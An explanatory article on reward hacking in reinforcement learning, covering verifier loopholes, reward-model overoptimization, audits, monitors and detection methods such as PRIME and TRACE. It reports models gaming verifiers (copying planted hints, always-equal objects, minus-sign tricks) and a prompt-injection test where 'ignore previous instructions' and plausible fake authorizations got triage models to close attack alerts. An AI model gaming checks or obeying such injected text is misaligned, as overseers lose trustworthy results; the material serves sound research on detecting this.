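| Errors among accepted answers at start | Leakage at start | Hack bias at start | Probability of a correct answer |
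|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | Rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | Fell |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | Rose |

With a leakage of −1, the errors' share starts to grow at 25% instead of 50%. The last two rows have the same accepted answers as the second row, and only the features of the rejected answers differ. So the verifier's initial error rate isn't enough to tell whether the errors will take over.

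The theorem describes the direction of change at one moment. The s terms shift during training, so growth can stop or reverse. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and a fixed verifier.

To test the idea with ordinary GRPO, Moya and colleagues used a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a wrong answer as a hint, but its last two digits were correct, so copying it earned full reward. Before GRPO, they used supervised training on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and 40% answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted an average of 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts across five runs, but only 2.2% were correct.

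The model saw correct answers and accepted errors equally often in the supervised stage. If it produced them equally often afterwards, the three-answer formula would predict no change in their ratio. Copying the hint probably took over because it works the same way for every prompt, while answering correctly requires applying the rules. The shortcut was unusually easy in this task because every prompt contained the hint.

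Moya and colleagues prove that training records alone cannot reveal accepted errors, so their remedy audits some accepted answers to see whether they are correct. It then adds a push against the errors found, leaving out any part that would change the overall acceptance rate. Any probability the push takes from accepted errors must therefore go to correct answers. The model reached 97.2% correct when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter of them were.

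### A leaky test suite that did little damage

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran an experiment with errors that occur in a widely used verifier, and preregistered the main question and the margin for answering it. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per problem, which catch many of these programs.

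Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps. One copy's reward came from the original tests and the other's came from the extra tests. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and scored both copies with extra tests on 292 other tasks.

The copy trained on the leaky tests finished 0.20 percentage points behind the other copy. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.75 points, within the registered margin of 1.5. Both copies improved, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second benchmark. Among the answers that the leaky tests rewarded, the share that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Two other small models gave similar results, with the share flat in one and falling in the other. The share also did not grow when training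 continued to 800 steps.

Zhang then checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests. About 48% were actually wrong (95% interval: 36% to 61%). The rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the extra tests. So only about 7% of the rewarded answers were verified errors.

Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the models already made instead of teaching them new ones. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models and kept only those that passed the leaky tests but failed the extra ones. For nine of the 11 most persistent errors, the typical wrong output was at least as common in these samples as after training. A check before training also predicted where the reward would go wrong. On tasks where the check had found accepted errors, 45.9% of the rewarded answers failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

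The experiment could not rule out an effect of 0.75 points, about a third of what the models gained from training, so it doesn't show that the leak was harmless. On 47 held-out tasks that also had leaky tests, the copy trained with leaky tests finished 1.6 points behind. But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap, and the gap did not clearly appear in the other models.

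### Why one set of errors grew and the other didn't

The starting share of accepted errors is part of the explanation. They made up about half of the accepted examples in Moya's language-model experiment, but only about 15% of the rewarded answers in Zhang's, even counting some that were not really wrong. However, accepted errors outnumbered correct programs on Zhang's leakiest tasks, so the three-answer formula would predict that errors grow there.

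That formula assumes the reward reinforces a single accepted error. For the most persistent error in Zhang's data, all 55 verified wrong programs were different. Suppose a model gives one correct program 20% of the time and each of 40 accepted wrong programs 1% of the time. The wrong programs are twice as common in total, but training pushes the correct one up 20 times as strongly as any single wrong one. If each program has its own adjustable score, the wrong programs' total share falls. Correct programs also come in many versions, so the outcome depends on which group is concentrated on fewer answers.

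A wrong program for one task is also usually useless for another. By contrast, copying the hint worked on every prompt in Moya's experiment, and listing labels worked on all the train puzzles that Helff and colleagues used, so each success made the same trick more likely elsewhere. This difference fits the conclusion of *Checking the Checkers* that errors tied to particular inputs, which the model can't trigger at will, tend to do limited or gradual damage.

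Finally, Zhang's models changed little, gaining two or three points, whereas Moya's model kept changing until the verifier accepted nearly everything. In the table for the three-answer case, most of the damage comes near the end. A larger model or a much longer run might therefore give a different result on the same tests, and Zhang also leaves this possibility open.

For a detector that gives only a yes-or-no verdict, a wrong label on one photograph resembles Zhang's errors. The detector can memorize that label, but doing so teaches it little about other photographs. But if every fake from one image generator is labeled "real", the detector can learn a rule that earns reward on all of them.

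### When the reward is a learned detector

Many rewards come from a *reward model*, which learns from examples to detect good answers and scores each answer. Its mistakes are systematic because it gives the same answer the same score each time, and the model being trained can search for answers that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard account in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data for smaller ones. The researchers then trained language models against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. Its change from the starting score roughly followed the curve

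d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting score at about 2.7 times that distance. The three-answer table shows the same pattern on a small scale. The share of correct answers rises from 10% to 12.5% and then falls to 4% as the reward keeps increasing.

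Newer work has found the same problem in *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution's reasoning and so act as detectors of faulty steps. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with such a reward, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In another, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions. Rephrasing should change only the wording, not the reasoning, so that part of the gain had been for style.

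Whether training exploits a weakness in the reward depends partly on chance. When a language-model judge gave a yes-or-no reward for mathematics answers, five of ten runs collapsed. The collapsed runs mostly settled on empty answers, within about 170 steps. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

The design of the reward model also matters. In one comparison from the survey, the trained model exploited a verifier that wrote out its judgement, but not one that only produced a score. In another, a larger verifier gave better results. The model trained against a verifier with 30 billion parameters reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a verifier with four billion. But Zhao and colleagues found that the smaller of two Qwen judges worked better.

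A reward model's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers it scores. One verifier that worked without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models, but only 17% of those from stronger models. A test before training can therefore overstate how well a reward model will work once training has changed the answers. Retraining the reward model on new answers can help, but those answers need reliable labels.

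## How can one find out what a detector has learned?

Moya and colleagues prove that no program can be sure of finding accepted errors from the training record alone, even if the record holds every photograph, answer and reward. A team that suspects such errors needs information from outside the training loop, such as a person's judgement of some answers or a test on new photographs.

### Why the training record is not enough

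Suppose the face detector describes its evidence before giving its verdict. The team wants both to be right, but the verifier checks only the verdict. The accepted answers might all be correct, or the ones that mention mismatched earrings might be wrong because they cite a fault that isn't there. Both accounts are consistent with the verifier's checks. We can compare the training run under each account, using the same starting model and random choices.

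1. The model receives the same first photograph and gives the same answer.
2. The verifier gives that answer the same reward, because it never checks the evidence.
3. The same reward leads to the same update, so the two models are still identical when the next photograph comes up.
4. This holds for every later photograph too, so the two runs leave identical records.
5. A *monitor*, meaning a program that reads the record and reports whether there are accepted errors, must give the same report for both runs. One of those reports is wrong.

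If training or the monitor involves chance, the monitor raises the alarm equally often under both accounts. A monitor that catches accepted errors 80% of the time also raises a false alarm 80% of the time when there are no accepted errors.

Knowing that errors exist doesn't show which answers are errors. For any account in which some answers are correct and others are errors, swapping the two gives another account that fits the verifier just as well. Each report the monitor makes about an answer is right under one account and wrong under the other, so the monitor is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them.

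The swap also limits automatic repairs, because a change that makes errors rarer under one account makes correct answers rarer under the opposite one. The drift penalty, for example, limits how far the probability of accepted errors can move, but not in which direction, and even that limit is loose. If the verifier accepts 40% of answers at the start, Moya's formulas guarantee that this probability moves by at most 10 percentage points only when the penalty weight is 30 or more, while *DeepSeekMath* used a weight of 0.04.

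The proof assumes a fixed verifier and a monitor with no knowledge of the task beyond the record. A person who opens a photograph and looks at the earrings is using knowledge that the record doesn't contain. If that knowledge rules out one of the two accounts, the proof no longer applies. Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, but dropping this assumption only allows more accounts, which doesn't help the monitor. The proof shows only that success can't be guaranteed, so a monitor may still succeed on a particular task.

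### What audits add

An *audit* is an independent check of whether an accepted answer is correct. Each audit rules out every account of what the detector has learned that disagrees with the result. Even a small number of audits is informative if the team picks the answers at random. For example, if 5% of accepted answers are errors, 59 audits will find at least one error about 95% of the time.

Moya's correction to training, described earlier, also relies on audits. Let h be the direction in the model's internal numbers that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest, and let g be the reward gradient, which does the same for the probability of acceptance. The obvious correction moves against h. But correct answers depend on many of the same internal numbers, and in a simulation with a small neural network, this correction at first made correct answers rarer along with the errors. The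 *projected* correction therefore removes the part of h that lies along g:

u = −λ(h − (h·g / |g|²)g)

Here λ sets the strength. The remainder is perpendicular to g, so it doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate is rising at that moment, and correct answers gain as much acceptance as errors lose.

The team can audit a random quarter of the accepted answers instead of all of them, and count each error it finds four times. The estimate of h is then right on average but noisier, and a single update may point the wrong way.

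In the digit-replacement experiment, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them. This may be because the task had one obvious trick, copying the hint, so correcting any error the audits found was likely to discourage the others too. In the simulation, which used a fixed set of audited answers, errors remained common when only a small share of them were audited. Moya and colleagues also assume that audits are always right, but acknowledge that mistaken audits can weaken the correction.

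If a shortcut such as image shape gives the right verdict on every training photograph, auditing the detector's training answers can't reveal it. To find it, one has to examine the data or test the detector on different inputs.

### Checking the data for shortcuts

The easiest check comes before training. The team gives a simple classifier only the fields that should be irrelevant, such as the file name or the image size, and sees whether it can predict the labels. The team can measure the result with AUC, which here is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real photograph. Fields that don't help predict the label give an AUC of 0.5, while image shape in the face team's training set would give 1.

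Canale ran this check on the simulated security logs. Identifiers, such as the names of accounts and machines, had an AUC of 0.50, so they were no better than chance for telling which events belonged to attacks. The AUC was 0.61 for the *schema* (which fields a record has), 0.63 for timing and 0.72 for the content of the events. Canale describes the leakage from schema and timing as small, but it isn't negligible compared with the 0.72 for content. Timing can also be legitimate evidence, because one of the simulated attacks uses production tools at night.

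Real data can be much worse. In Canale's collection of Linux programs, 61% of the harmless ones had a position-independent format, compared with 0.85% of the malware. A rule that labels every program without this format as malware has an AUC of about 0.80.

A high AUC shows that a shortcut is available, but the detector may not use it. A low AUC is evidence against a shortcut only for the fields and classifier that the team tried, because several weak cues can add up to a strong one.

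### Changing one thing at a time

A *paired test* compares the detector's verdicts on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a real photograph and the same photograph cropped to a square, as suggested earlier. The team can also change only the target, by adding a fault to a real face without changing the photograph's shape. Adding a fault should change the verdict to "fake", but cropping should not. If adding a fault changes 80 of 100 verdicts and cropping changes 30, the detector uses both faults and shape.

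Edits can leave traces of their own. Saving the cropped photograph, for example, may blur it slightly, so the team also needs copies saved again without cropping. It should also give the detector some unchanged photographs twice, because a model that samples its answers may change its verdict by chance. When Canale repeated one triage run, all 169 verdicts stayed the same, but Gemini 4 did not always repeat its verdicts even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

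In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used a paired test to tell solving from copying. They trained models on mathematics problems with the correct answer placed before each question, where it looked like a problem number. Then they replaced it with a wrong number. They counted an answer as copied if the model was right with the correct number in place and wrong after the change. In one example, the model calculated that a horse on a chessboard could earn 2 carrots, then concluded that the answer was 0. That was the number printed before the question, though the model's written reasoning never referred to the printed number.

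A paired test covers only the edits that somebody thinks of. Canale added phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" to fields that an attacker can write in, and compared the verdicts on the same alerts with and without them. The phrases led Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close one attack and Gemini 4 to close none, so both models looked almost immune. Then Canale let another model write the text, see the verdict and try again. Of the attacks that flash-lite had not closed without added text, the attacking model got 22% closed on its first attempt and 56% within eight. The successful texts were plausible excuses, such as a claim that a team had authorized the activity, and contained no instructions.

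### New types and repeated runs

Testing on held-out attack types can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, as it did in Canale's triage experiment. The drop was even larger for the complete detection pipeline, which had Gemini 4 at the end. It found 113 of 128 attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types.

To check whether the new types are just harder, the team can train a second detector on those types too. If it does well on fresh examples of them, difficulty alone can't explain the first detector's failure. Good results on held-out types are limited evidence when the types share a source. Canale wrote all 26 attack types for one simulator, so they could all share a quirk of that simulator.

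Teams should also hold out types of harmless input, because a test that holds out only harmful types would miss false alarms on unfamiliar harmless ones. At an alarm threshold of 0.5, the malware detector MalConv flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar tools and 29.9% of those built with an unfamiliar toolchain.

A single training run may also succeed by luck. If a training recipe fails in half of all runs, there is a 50% chance that one run will miss the problem and about a 3% chance that five runs will. If it fails in one run in ten, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Canale's six GRPO runs wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of the held-out attack alerts, so any one of them would have given a poor idea of the range. But repeated runs on the same data can't expose a shortcut in that data, because every run is likely to learn it.

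Testing on fresh data also helps show whether a good result was luck. On three simulated worlds, 25 detected attacks depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and it lost none. That result is compatible with a true loss rate as high as 11%. On three more worlds, which Canale generated after finalizing the design, Gemini 4 lost four attacks.

### Curves instead of one figure

A full curve shows the hit rate at every false-alarm rate instead of at a single alarm threshold. The table gives two points on that curve for four of Canale's simpler detectors, which use rules and statistics rather than a language model. Signatures match single events against known patterns. Fusion adds up weak signals about the same person or machine, and graph fusion also passes those signals on to linked people and machines. Rarity weighting discounts signals from rules that fire often, and tuning suppresses rules for activity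 known to be harmless.

| Detector | Attacks found at its own threshold | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Graph fusion | 76% | 688 | 18% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Tuned, rarity-weighted graph fusion | 71% | 19 | 71% |

By hit rate alone, signatures beat the last detector. Analysts who can handle ten false alarms a day would find nothing with them.

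The figures in the last column are slightly optimistic, because Canale chose each threshold using the correct labels of the worlds being scored. With thresholds fixed in advance on other worlds, every tuned or rarity-weighted fusion detector exceeded ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven test worlds. A curve therefore shows what a detector could achieve, which may be better than what a team would get with a fixed threshold on new data.

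A detector that gives only a verdict provides one point on the curve. The team can get the other points from the probability the model assigns to the word "fake", or by asking the model many times and measuring the share of "fake" answers. The model's stated confidence may be useless for this, as it was with Canale's trained models, which always gave 0.9.

### Asking the model about its verifier

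Tests of behaviour find a problem only after it has appeared. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for an earlier sign by asking whether a model learns to predict what its verifier accepts before it starts exploiting the gap between the verifier and the task. They call this predictive ability PRIME.

The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on programming problems. They based the reward on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the correct output succeeded. They classed a program as an exploit if it scored at least 80% on the reward tests but less than 10% on a complete set of tests that was not used for the reward.

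At each stage of training, the researchers showed the model the same set of programs and asked whether each program solved the task, whether the reward tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict these scores from the model's internal activity just before it answered. The table shows the training step at which each ability appeared.

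| Ability | In the model's answers | In its internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting what the reward tests accept | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining how to exploit them | 103 | 96 |

Sustained exploitation began at about step 164. By the end, the model passed 86% of the reward tests but only 12% of the complete tests, down from a peak of 49%.

The PRIME score is the share of a fixed set of exploits for which the model's answers rate highly on all three abilities. It predicted later behaviour better than current behaviour alone did. Among checkpoints where exploits made up less than 5% of the model's programs, the average share of exploits twenty steps later was 5% for those with the lowest PRIME scores and 37% for those with the highest. The comparison used 200 checkpoints, but neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are similar, so this is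 weaker evidence than 200 separate runs would be.

A high score shows that the model can explain an exploit, which a good code reviewer could also do without using one. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was already exploiting incomplete tests and switched it to a reward based on complete ones. Exploits fell from 40% of its programs to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the flawed reward, sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. So a high score suggests that the model could exploit a flawed reward, but it doesn't show whether the model is doing so now.

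On held-out examples, the probes reached AUCs of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85 for the three abilities. Removing the corresponding directions from the model's internal activity cut exploitation by 26 percentage points and only lowered accuracy on a separate coding test from 61% to 59%. This suggests that the directions contribute to exploitation. But removing them also increased ordinary failures, and Beigi and colleagues don't present it as a fix without side effects.

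PRIME is consistent with Moya's proof because it uses outside information. The complete tests distinguish exploits from real solutions, and the judges draw on knowledge of how people game tests. A team whose best check was its verifier could not have built the fixed set of exploits.

### Measuring how much reasoning a reward needs

Wang and colleagues looked for copied answers with another method, TRACE, which is based on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. TRACE cuts the model's written reasoning short at several points and forces an answer each time. It then plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and takes the area under the curve.

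Suppose TRACE cuts the reasoning at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. A model that solves the problem might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for an area of about 0.28. A model that copies the answer might earn 0.8 at the first cut and 1 at all the others, for an area of about 0.98. TRACE flags an answer when its area is above the average area for the model before reinforcement learning.

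The researchers tested TRACE on mathematics and programming tasks with planted loopholes, and compared it with a larger language model that read the reasoning and judged whether the answer was an exploit. In one test with a three-billion-parameter model and the answer planted in the prompt, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1 on mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the larger model. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. TRACE also worked when a second loophole made the verifier accept any negative number. The trained model often reasoned normally and then put a minus sign before its answer, which the model reading the reasoning usually missed. When TRACE cut the reasoning short, the trained model gave negative answers from the earliest cuts.

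Wang and colleagues also report that TRACE can uncover unknown loopholes. They sorted answers into two groups by TRACE score, and a language model that compared the groups identified the planted problem numbers. The scores helped, because sorting the answers by the larger model's judgements did not lead to the same finding. But they had also helped the language model by telling it in its instructions that exploited questions typically have hints at the beginning.

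TRACE needs no labels for individual answers. This doesn't contradict the proof, because TRACE adds an assumption about effort and also assumes that the starting model doesn't already exploit the loophole. If a problem is easy, a model may know the correct answer at once and then write a long explanation. This gives the same curve as copying, so one can't tell from the curve which of the two happened.

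This is a serious problem for detectors with a yes-or-no verdict. A forced guess is right about half the time without any reasoning, and a detector that sees a real fault immediately gets the same high score as one that checks the image's shape. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions relied less on written reasoning. They also warn against using TRACE as a penalty in training, because they expect models would learn to produce the exploit only after the full reasoning, which would keep the score low. They have not tested this.
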